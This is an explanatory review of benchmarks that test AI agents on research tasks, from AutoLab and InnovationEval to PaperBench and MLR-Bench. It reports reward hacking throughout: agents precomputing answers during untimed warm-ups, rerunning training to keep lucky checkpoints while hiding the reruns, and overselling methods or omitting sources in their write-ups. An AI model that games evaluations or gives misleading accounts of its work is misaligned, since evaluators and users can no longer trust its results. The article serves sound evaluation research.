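One of Gemini's lessons was a way to cheat. On a later task, which was to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, Gemini's program computed the fingerprint during an untimed warm-up and returned the stored result when the timer was running. Gemini's best-of-three score on the task rose by 0.620, although its program computed fingerprints no faster. Process measures based on the verifier's scores would count this as excellent progress.

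### Counting new approaches

To find out how often agents had new ideas, Li and colleagues took the best of each model's three solutions to each task, 252 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into eight categories, using the changes to the code, the agent's journal and a description of the usual technique for the task. The team then checked every solution it had labelled a new approach, and kept the label for three.

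The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Another 16 solutions exploited the evaluation, and half of these came from GPT-5.5. In one case, a Claude agent was supposed to calculate how many edits separate each of a million pairs of words. It got full marks by working out how the verifier generated the pairs, calculating all the answers during the warm-up and looking them up during the timed test.

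The three new approaches came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat 2.0. Kimi had to predict the next frames of a video, and its program estimated how the objects were moving and shifted the picture accordingly. Video compression has used much the same idea for decades, so it is new only compared with the usual approach to this task. Li and colleagues say all three approaches are new in how they use familiar components.

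The count is probably too low. The rubric required the judge to reject uncertain cases, and people checked the solutions it accepted, so few false positives are likely to remain. But they did not check the solutions it rejected. Even if the team had read 50 of those at random and found nothing new, up to about 6% of the rejected solutions, or some 14, could still have been new at the 95% confidence level, which would be several times the published count.

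There is also little reason to trust model judges on novelty in general. *rTaste* (2026) cites two studies of research ideas in which automated judges reproduced experts' preferences only partially or little better than chance. On MLRC-Bench, o1's ratings of innovativeness were almost uncorrelated with performance. Opus 4.8's task was easier because it compared finished code with a named technique, but nobody measured its accuracy.

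Human judges can be wrong too, particularly about ideas that nobody has tried. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on human ideas.

The main result would be hard to interpret even with a perfect judge, because there is no human comparison. Many of AutoLab's expert solutions use textbook techniques and might not count as new approaches either. The agents were asked only for a better result, not for a new idea. The team also looked only at the best-scoring solutions, which excludes any new idea that scored lower than an ordinary one and probably makes exploits look more common than they are across all runs. So the review shows that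 agents can do well on AutoLab without inventing much, but not how inventive they would be on a problem that known methods can't solve. That is easier to test by withholding a published discovery and asking the agent to match it.

### The same format in other sciences

AutoLab's tasks all come from computing. The Research Entrance Exam (REE) applies a similar format to 100 problems from 23 scientific domains. The problems come from active research, and domain experts reviewed each one (Xuan, 2026). Agents have up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution, and the benchmark compares the result with an established expert solution under similar conditions.

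Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, both agents overtook the expert within the first two hours. These results are much stronger than the AutoLab scores from earlier in the year, and they cover all five of the benchmark's broad scientific areas. The difference between the two agents is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that Opus is better. As on AutoLab, the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods.

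Other benchmarks use a stricter reference, the best published result. On *NatureBench* (2026), which draws its tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals, agents matched the published result at rates ranging from 17.9% in biomedical modelling to 60.0% in relational reasoning. Those results are from June and came from older agents than those in REE. Some of the difference in results is probably real progress, and some probably comes from the choice of reference, since an established method may be much worse than the best one. An evaluator could separate the two by running the same agents on both benchmarks.

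*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) also scores agents against the best published result, which earns a score of 1 on each of its 20 machine-learning tasks. It provides no starter code, so the agent has to decide how to set up the problem. Agents beat the published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old when the benchmark appeared in February 2026, so current agents would probably do better.

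### Beating an expert's solution

If an agent beats the reference solution on held-out inputs without cheating, it has produced something better than an expert did, and people may be able to use it right away. It doesn't matter much to them whether the method is new. Much scientific work is adapting known methods to new problems, and an agent that can do this in two hours is valuable.

But AutoLab compares each agent with only one expert solution, and the expert may have stopped improving it once it was good enough. In the original tests, 10 of the 11 main models beat the expert in at least one run of the attention task, but none did on the SHA-256 task. The models are unlikely to be that much better at one subject than the other, so the expert solutions probably differ in how close they are to the best possible program. This is less of a problem for MLE-bench because it compares each agent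 with many competitors. A fairer test of an agent against an expert would give both the same starting program, tools and time.

As in MLAgentBench, someone else also gives the agent its question, its metric and usually a starter program. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a six-day study without most of this help. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 got the same starting points as two human teams who were preparing conference papers on open problems. It did substantial engineering work, but neither of its papers made real progress on the problem, and experts rejected both. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which appears to report the same study, attributes this to the agents misjudging what was good enough to publish, responding unimaginatively to flaws in the research design and being poor at backing out of dead ends. Two papers are a small sample, and Opus 5.5 might do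 better. However, an agent with all of these weaknesses could still score well on AutoLab, because the verifier determines what is good enough and someone else has designed the study.

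## InnovationEval: trying to match a discovery the agent has not seen

Agents can do well on AutoLab without a new idea. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, a test that requires one. The agent must invent a technique for training language models. Epoch then compares the gain from the agent's technique with the gain from one that human researchers published after the agent's training data ends. The agent can't have read the human solution, but the evaluators know that it exists and how well it works.

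### The task

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days. The agents started from a strong existing method and had to find an idea, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. They had no internet access, so they could not look up recent papers.

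Epoch still chose the problem and the metrics, but "find a better way to train this model" leaves the agent far more to decide than most AutoLab tasks do, where the agent can often see which part of a program is slow.

The human technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026). It improves on a common way of training models to write code or do mathematics, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model receives a single number as its reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a 300-token solution fails because of one wrong index, the reward is 0 for the whole solution, with no information about which token was wrong.

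But the computer often returns more than a number, such as an error message that names the faulty line. SDPO adds this message to the model's prompt and has the same model recalculate how likely it would be to write each token of its failed attempt. The wrong index becomes much less likely, while most other tokens stay about as likely as before. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the message towards the ones it gives with it. The model acts as its own teacher and gets a correction for every token instead of one grade for the whole attempt.

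SDPO is a reasonable target because all its components were available to an agent trained on the earlier literature. Researchers had long trained one model to imitate another (*distillation*), and models could already use error messages to fix their code.

### Why the gain is 35% or 15%

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's improved it slightly, achieving 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%.

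A hypothetical example shows how running time can make such a difference. Suppose the existing method reaches 60% accuracy in ten hours of training and the published technique reaches 70%, a gain of 10 points. The agent's method reaches 63.5% after the same number of training steps, which is 35% of the gain. But each step takes twice as long, so the run lasts 20 hours. After ten hours, the agent's method has completed only half of its steps and reached, say, 61.5%, which is 15% of the gain. The existing method might also have improved with 20 hours of training, in which case some of the agent's 3.5 points came from extra computing rather than a better idea.

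The right comparison depends on whether training problems or GPU time is scarcer. A developer with few training problems and plenty of GPUs might accept a slower method that learns more from each problem. Most developers are short of GPU time, so the comparison at equal running time is the useful one for them. Owen and Bye's 15% also excludes gains they considered outside the task, so slower training may not explain the whole drop from 35%.

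The adjustment changes the result from a partial success to a near failure. Even the 35% would be weak evidence of discovery, because Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to.

### Keeping the luckiest training run

Both agents also inflated their results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well.

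Two training runs with the same method rarely end with the same score. The training examples come in a different random order each time, and in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts vary too. If an agent repeats the run and reports only the best score, the reported score rises even when the method is useless. For normally distributed noise, the chance that all n runs score less than z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ten runs, this chance is one half at z = 1.5, so the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean about half the time. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

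| Training runs of a useless method | Average position of the best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that at least one run is 2 or more above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |

Suppose that in the invented example, where the published gain is 10 points, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. An agent that ran a method that gave no real improvement ten times and kept the best result would show a gain of about 1.5 points, or 15% of the published gain. This inflation grows slowly with more runs, but an agent with 3,000 GPU-hours could do many of them.

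Choosing the best of several runs was legitimate on AutoLab because the aim was to produce one fast program. InnovationEval instead tests techniques. A lucky training run may produce a model that really is better than the others, but the next person to use the technique won't get the same luck.

According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention them. Owen and Bye call the behaviour likely reward hacking. They can't tell how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but the distinction matters little to someone who wants to use the results.

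Both agents also oversold their methods without stating anything false. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed they had built on it. Such omissions are harder to spot than the false claims agents make in papers on open scientific problems, because every sentence in the write-up may be accurate.

Hidden test data would catch only some of this. A checkpoint that scored higher only because it suited the test questions would lose its advantage on new ones. But if the lucky run produced a better model, that model would still score higher on the hidden data, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the technique.

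The most direct control is for the evaluator to train new models with the agent's final method, using new random seeds, and report the average. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ran each solution 200 times in its small CIFAR-10 test, which cuts the standard error to about a fourteenth of the standard deviation between runs. That is easy when a run takes about two seconds, but post-training a language model takes far longer. An evaluator might manage only five runs, which leaves a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. The resulting average is much less precise, but it is still not biased towards lucky results.

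If even five runs take too much compute, the evaluator can give the existing method as many attempts as the agent's method had and compare the best result from each. Luck then cancels out on average if the two methods' scores vary by similar amounts. An automatic log of every training run would at least show how many attempts the agent made. To test whether a claimed mechanism improves the score, the evaluator can remove it and retrain. If the score stays the same, something else caused the improvement.

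### Having the idea and making it work

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 while Epoch was still preparing its results. Both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch could therefore not use them to test whether an agent can discover SDPO, but they could help show whether an agent that already knows the idea can make it work.

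Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly reimplementing SDPO and deriving its own method from the result. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. It then presented another change as its main novelty, though that contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the paper's score.

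Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. This fits the results from MLRC-Bench, where human ideas did not raise GPT-4o's average score. Fable 5.1's failure is the most revealing, because human researchers had got the same method to work. Its negative results probably came from a bug or poor settings, but it dropped the method instead of finding the fault. An experienced researcher who had read the paper would have been slower to blame the idea.

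But the runs don't show that coming up with ideas is easy, since Astra's score suggests that knowing the answer helped. Astra is also newer than Sol, so its higher score could come partly from better engineering. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could give the same model the task with and without the paper, several times each. Epoch's runs with Fable 5 are closest to this comparison.

A shortfall also means less if the published method can't reach its published score in the agents' environment. Human replications often fall short too, because a paper leaves out a setting that matters. The best check is to run the original method in the agents' environment.

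### What one paper can establish

InnovationEval has so far used one human discovery. An agent that could match one published technique in five would still fail on a randomly chosen one 80% of the time. After a single failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's true success rate is 95%. Ten failures on ten papers would lower that limit to 26%, but would take 30,000 GPU-hours per agent. InnovationEval measures how much of the gain an agent achieves, which gives somewhat more information than a pass or a failure, but a low score on one paper still doesn't show whether the agent is weak or the paper is unusually hard.

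The human result in this comparison was also selected for its success. Researchers publish the techniques that work, and nobody knows how many other groups spent similar computing power on post-training and found nothing. Most human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same starting code would probably not invent something as good as SDPO either. The test therefore measures whether an agent can match successful research, which is what matters to someone hoping to automate such work, rather than how agents compare with typical researchers.

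The low scores are more convincing alongside the record of what the agents did. An agent can score low because it ran out of time on a promising idea or because it started rerunning a useless method to improve its numbers, and the record helps show which happened. Owen and Bye still think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done, and they plan to repeat the test with more papers.

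### ResearchGym: five papers and their baselines

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) applied a similar design to more papers, with a much smaller budget for each. They started with 1,387 papers that won special recognition at four machine-learning conferences in 2025. They used a language model and simple filters to remove papers that had no public code, had no experiments or needed a lot of computing power, then picked five of the remaining 90 by hand. The subjects include explaining a model's predictions from time series and teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones.

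For each paper, the team kept the data, the evaluation code and the existing methods the paper compared against, but removed the new method. People checked that the remaining files contained no hint of it. The team also put the new method back into each environment and found that it came close to its published scores, so a broken setup would not explain an agent's failure. The five papers yield 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings on which the agent has to test its method. An agent has one GPU for up to 24 hours.

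An agent using GPT-5 attempted each paper three times. It beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5% on the time-series task. In that run, it also beat the human researchers' withheld method. On average, it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this contrast as a gap between capability and reliability. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap.

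All of these models are now old. If we treat the runs as independent, one success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.2% to 32%. The successful run is still interesting because the agent was weak by current standards. If a model can occasionally beat a recent paper, an evaluator who runs it once per task may easily miss that ability.

ResearchGym's normalised scores can make an agent look closer to the published discovery than it is. They divide the agent's score by the published method's score, without first subtracting the baseline as MLRC-Bench does. Suppose the baseline is an existing method that gets 80%, and the published method gets 84%. An agent that submits the existing method unchanged has made no progress towards the discovery, but it gets 0.95 on ResearchGym's scale and zero on MLRC-Bench's.

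### FrontierCS 2: beating the deleted code

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, robotics and cryptography. For all but one task, the researchers took the code released with a paper and deleted the part that contained the paper's contribution. The agent has five hours to write a replacement. It can submit versions at any time and have each scored on a development set, but it cannot see the original code or the final tests and has no internet access. At the end it must choose one version itself, because knowing which result to trust is part of a researcher's job.

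To pass, that version has to meet a threshold on every metric in every final test. One task involves a method that speeds up video generation by estimating some calculations instead of doing them exactly. The replacement must keep three measures of picture quality within narrow limits and take at most 96% as long as the original code, so an agent that reproduced the original exactly from memory would fail.

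Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. Every agent failed the same 16 tasks, so Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 32 that any agent passed. Because each agent attempted each task only once, the 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

| | InnovationEval | ResearchGym | FrontierCS 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 5 | 48 |
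| What the agent starts from | An existing training method | Existing methods and evaluation code | A program with one part missing |
| Budget per run | 3,000 GPU-hours | Up to 24 hours on one GPU | 5 hours |
| Standard | The gain of the published technique | The published method's score | The authors' code, on every metric |
| Main result | Sol achieved 15% of the gain | GPT-5 beat existing methods in 1 of 15 runs | Opus 5.5 passed 58% of runs |

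The rates in the table are not comparable, because the models, subjects and standards all differ. It probably also matters how much the agent can learn about the answer from its starting files. In the video task, the deleted functions are still declared and other parts of the program still call them, so the agent knows where the contribution belongs and roughly what form it takes. On InnovationEval, the agent had to work out where to make an improvement as well as what the improvement should be.

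Failing a task on FrontierCS 2 doesn't always mean a poor result, either. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra kept the researchers' general design but regularly measured the error of its estimates instead of predicting it. Its code was faster than the researchers' on every clip and produced a more accurate picture on average, but it failed because picture quality fell outside the limits on two clips. Many users would prefer Astra's version, though a strict rule stops agents from sacrificing quality for speed.

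The opposite problem is that a pass may hide a good idea. In a task on reading a database without revealing which entry the reader wants, Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a trick that some disk arrays use to recover lost data. This cut the data per lookup far more than any other passing solution. GPT-6.1 Sol saved much less data but scored slightly higher. Mang and colleagues noticed the checksum idea only when they read the agents' code.

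### Why these tests expire

Once a paper is public, developers may include it in the training data of their next model. SDPO appeared in January 2026, and by October the newest models had probably been trained on it. The models that people most want to test usually have the latest training data, so an evaluator needs a newer paper to test them. Scores on different papers can't be used to track progress, because one discovery may be much harder to match than another. The evaluator can fix this by also running older models on the new paper, which isn't in their training data either, but each comparison takes another 3,000 GPU-hours.

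Even finding out whether a model knows a paper is difficult. In a test from *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, models had to name the researchers behind four recent papers. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named four of one paper's five researchers. They may have memorised the names, or they may have guessed, since many of the same people had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject. The test could also miss a model that remembers a method but not who invented it. Epoch had stronger evidence that Astra knew of SDPO, because Astra searched for it by name.

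Older source papers make the problem worse. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes tasks built from papers published since 2024, with each paper's method and findings withheld. Current models were probably trained on many of those papers. Some of the sources for FrontierCS 2 date from 2023. Its high standard gives some protection, because an agent can't improve on a paper just by remembering it. But an agent that knows the original method can spend its five hours on improvements. Mang and colleagues also keep more than 100 further tasks private, which excludes the tasks from training data but not any published papers they are based on.

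Using unpublished research avoids the dependence on training dates. The two papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* were unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, so no model could have read them, however recent its training data. The researchers who wrote them reviewed the agents' attempts. A second model in a different harness failed in the same ways. This design needs researchers who will share unfinished work and spend time judging the results, and each paper is useful only until it comes out. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether agents can carry out an idea can more easily give them the paper from the start.

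## PaperBench: grading the replication of published papers

In April 2025, OpenAI released PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents receive a published machine-learning paper and try to reproduce its experiments. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for special presentation. Replicating one takes a human expert at least several days.

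A paper may report dozens of results, and an agent that runs out of time may have replicated only some of them, so no single number measures its success. PaperBench therefore has a rubric for each paper. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 separately graded conditions.

The agent gets the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric. It may search the web, but not for the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The team disqualified 10 of 646 runs for breaking this rule.

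The agent submits its code with a script that runs all the experiments. Evaluators copy the submission to a fresh computer and run the script there, and only the output of that run counts as a result. The run could take up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, so most can't have run much of what the papers describe.

### From a paper to a tree of conditions

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help, and each rubric took several weeks.

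A rubric starts with one broad condition, for example that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Its writers split this into a condition for each contribution, split those into narrower ones, and stop when an expert who knows the paper could check each remaining condition in under 15 minutes. These last conditions are the leaves of the tree, and the judge grades only them, with a 1 or a 0. There are three types:

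- Code development: the source code correctly implements some part of the method.
- Execution: the script ran a particular experiment.
- Result match: the output agrees with a particular result in the paper.

Every condition has a weight for its importance relative to the others under the same parent, however hard it is to meet. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent's score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

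Here wᵢ is the weight of child i and sᵢ is its score. PaperBench repeats this calculation at each level up to the top. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats an old one, and its rubric has two branches with two leaves each.

| Branch and weight | Leaf and weight | Grade | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, 2 | The code computes the new loss function correctly, 3 | 1 | 30% |
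| Method, 2 | The code follows the paper's training schedule, 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Comparison, 3 | The script trains both methods and records their accuracy, 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Comparison, 3 | The new method is more accurate than the old one, 2 | 0 | 40% |

The method branch scores 3/4 and the comparison branch 1/3, so the total is (2 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/3) / 5, or 50%. Adding ten leaves about the loss function would not change the method branch's 40% share of the total. This is useful because the real rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves, depending on the paper.

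Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the tree doesn't record which conditions depend on which others. In the example, an agent with a faulty loss function could still get 40% for the comparison if its method happened to win.

Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 check code, 4,076 check execution, and 566 (about 7%) check results. Starace and colleagues point out that the result leaves would be enough in principle, because replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other leaves to give partial credit, so an agent can get a respectable score without replicating any finding.

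### Testing the model judge

PaperBench estimates that human grading costs about $1,200 per submission, for 12 hours' work. A model judge using OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66. The judge grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the condition and the relevant files. If the submission is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

The team tested this judge by comparing the models' grades with those people gave, leaf by leaf, to partial replications of five papers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the judge's passes that people also passed) and recall (the share of people's passes that the judge also passed). A score of 1 would be perfect agreement.

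| Judge | All leaves | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grades | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

The o3-mini judge disagreed with human graders on about one condition in six. These errors may not cancel out in the total score. If the judge wrongly passed 17% of the unmet conditions and wrongly failed 17% of the met ones, a submission that deserved 20% would get about 30%, and one that deserved 80% would get about 70%. The real errors can't be that uniform, because an empty submission would then get 17%, whereas three of the tested agents scored below 5%. The judge's error rate therefore depends on what it is grading, and five papers are too few to estimate it well.

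The judge is weakest at grading code, where it has to decide whether a program is correct without seeing its output. When it grades results, it sees the output files and the log but not the source code, so a program that simply wrote out the paper's numbers might pass. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes and suggest testing judges on submissions designed to fool them. They also treat the human grades as correct, so the F1 scores don't account for human grading errors.

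Still, splitting the work into small conditions seems to help a lot. In one experiment, the team merged a rubric's leaves into broader conditions and had o3-mini regrade the same submission.

| Conditions graded | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 9 | 48% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 90 | 27% |
| 361 (the full rubric) | 25% |

Grading 30 conditions cost a tenth as much as grading all 361 and gave nearly the same score. Grading the whole submission at once gave an implausible score, 68 points away. This was only one submission, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it is a reason to distrust model reviewers that give a complete paper one overall verdict. Such verdicts can also depend heavily on which model is the judge. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce papers' claims, cites an automated research system whose papers one model judged comparable to the human originals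 in 13.64% of cases and another in 81.82%.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best agent in the main 2025 experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming to be finished or stuck. A second harness kept the agents working for the full 12 hours and prompted them to take one step at a time. It raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%.

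Claude earned its 21.0% almost entirely by writing code. It scored 35.4% on the code conditions, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results. The agents could write plausible programs, but they rarely got as far as running the experiments.

PaperBench recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning to compare with the agents. They made three attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% and o1 averaged 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but gained little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it compares their best of three attempts with o1's average. Even so, they scored only 8.9% on the result conditions, so 100% was not a realistic target for two days' work.

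These scores are now history. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model group, published the following PaperBench scores with the release of its own Qwen3.8-Max.

| Model | Score on code conditions only |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |

Qwen's scores come from Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code conditions and never runs the code. They should therefore be compared with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, but only loosely, because Qwen used a different harness and had Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The papers are also from 2024, and the code for most of them is online. Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned it in training.

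Agents have clearly become much better at writing this kind of code, but Code-Dev is a poor guide to whether the code reproduces the papers' results. Across o1's runs, the correlation between Code-Dev scores and full scores was only 0.48. Code-Dev also depends entirely on the type of condition that the 2025 judges graded least reliably.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the full replication of 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics and computational chemistry. Agents must use each field's specialised simulation software, and evaluators again run every submission from scratch. GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 59.1%, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent reached the threshold.

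The ten agents averaged about 62% both for setting up the models and for running them, but 43% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. In one task, about a device that couples light into a chip, Astra got full marks for execution and 41.9% for validation. Its simulation ran properly but did not establish the paper's result. Code-Dev can't detect this kind of failure.

### ResearchClawBench: hiding the paper

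In PaperBench, the agent works from a paper that describes the experiments to run. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the agent has to rediscover a paper's findings without seeing the paper. The benchmark's 40 tasks cover ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience. The agent gets a research question, some related literature and the raw data, and has to plan the analysis, carry it out and write a report with figures.

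In one astronomy task, the data are estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes. Some theories predict very light particles that would slow a black hole's spin, so the agent can use the data to work out which particle masses are unlikely. Experts turned the target paper's main findings and figures into weighted conditions. Reading the black-hole data correctly counts for 20% of this task's score, and calculating the curve of excluded masses counts for 30%.

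OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grades the report against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as good as the target paper's, and a higher score is supposed to mean the agent did better than the paper.

No system's average score came close to 50. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 21.5, and Opus 4.7 in a plain harness scored 20.7. Taking the best score from 17 models on each task raised the average only to 26.5. Claude Code's averages by field ranged from 5.5 in neuroscience to 32.3 in physics. These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

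The reports looked better than they were. Most agents scored above 70 for professionalism on a separate scale, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the rubric scores. The laboratory's researchers also sorted the failures in 280 runs by type. Agents usually finished their analysis and wrote it up, but they used a different experimental design from the target paper's, produced evidence that didn't match, or missed the central finding.

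### Does the rubric reward good science or likeness?

This list of failures counts a difference from the target paper as an error, even though two competent scientists with the same data might choose different methods. An agent with a sound protocol of its own could end up in the same category as one with a bad protocol. The agent can't see the rubric, so it can't know which analyses the experts expect.

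One physics task asks the agent to estimate how accurately a quantum computer ran a set of random circuits. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, correctly found that accuracy falls as the circuits get deeper, and scored 40 and 47 on two conditions about this trend. Its total was only 27.45, though this was the highest of any agent on the task. It had not predicted the accuracy from the number of operations in each circuit, or included a check using mirror circuits, which undo their own operations so that the right answer is known in advance.

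Much of that penalty seems fair, since a physicist would want some independent check on the estimate and OpenClaw's evidence was thin. But there may be good checks besides those in the target paper, and an agent that had devised one might have lost the same marks.

*ResearchClawBench* acknowledges that pure replication can penalise "scientifically meaningful deviations", but says its rubrics treat the target paper as a reference study instead of an answer key. The judge is supposed to assess whether the agent's evidence is weaker or stronger than the paper's, and the upper half of the scale allows for work better than the paper's.

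This reply is only partly convincing. Each condition still comes from a specific finding or figure in the target paper and includes technical keywords for the judge to look for. A better measurement of the same quantity could score above 50, but it is unclear how a good argument that bypasses the quantity would earn marks. The upper half of the scale has also been little used, since the highest average for any system in any field was 38.3.

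The objection is weaker against PaperBench, because the agent is given the paper and its job is to follow it. The choice of weights is still partly arbitrary. Starace and colleagues write that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid", and that they worked with the papers' authors to decide what mattered most. In the four-leaf example, swapping the weights of the two branches would raise the score from 50% to 58% without any change in the agent's work, so small differences between agents' scores mean little.

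For each task, Wu and colleagues have experts write down which alternative methods are valid before any agent starts, and two other experts review the task for fairness. They also grade successful, partly successful and invalid solutions to check that the rubric distinguishes them. This should keep an agent from losing marks for using a well-known alternative, but not for finding a method the experts hadn't thought of.

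A direct test would be to give a ResearchClawBench task to scientists who have not read the target paper. Other experts could confirm that the scientists' work was sound, and the judge could then grade it against the rubric. If sound human work also scored about 25, the agents' low scores would be due more to the rubric than to the agents' ability. If it scored near 50, the objection would be much weaker.

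Even a rubric that passed this test would work only for questions that already have a published answer. *ResearchClawBench* lists this among its limitations, noting that judging a truly new conclusion needs a more reliable method than a rubric built around an existing paper.

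## MLR-Bench: AI reviewers as judges of complete papers

When no published paper exists to build a rubric from, an evaluator can ask reviewers to score the finished work, as conferences do. Human reviewers are slow and scarce, so *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead.

The benchmark has 201 tasks, each based on the description of a workshop at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a lower bar for accepting papers. The description gives a theme, such as building trust in language models, and a list of possible topics. The agent gets no metric, dataset or baseline and has to find its own research question.

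The agent works in four stages. It writes an idea of up to 200 words, expands it into a proposal using a literature search, runs experiments and writes the paper. Evaluators can score each stage separately or only the final paper. To keep the work manageable, the team ran experiments for only ten of the 201 tasks and used Anthropic's Claude Code for all ten.

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score each paper from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the benchmark averages their scores. The judges also get the paper's code.

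| Criterion | What the judge considers |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the paper is well written and organised |
| Novelty | Whether the ideas and findings are original |
| Soundness | Whether the methods are appropriate and the results real, supported by the data and consistent with the code |
| Significance | Whether the problem is important and the work likely to have a lasting effect |
| Overall | Whether the paper is good enough for a leading conference or journal |

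The judge assigns the overall score separately, because one serious weakness can outweigh a paper's strengths. It makes a few broad assessments, whereas PaperBench's judge grades hundreds of specific conditions.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the ideas and papers, the agent averaged 7.75 for clarity and 7.10 for novelty but only 4.05 for soundness and 4.70 overall. Chen and colleagues treat 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The other two models tested, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same pattern with slightly lower scores.

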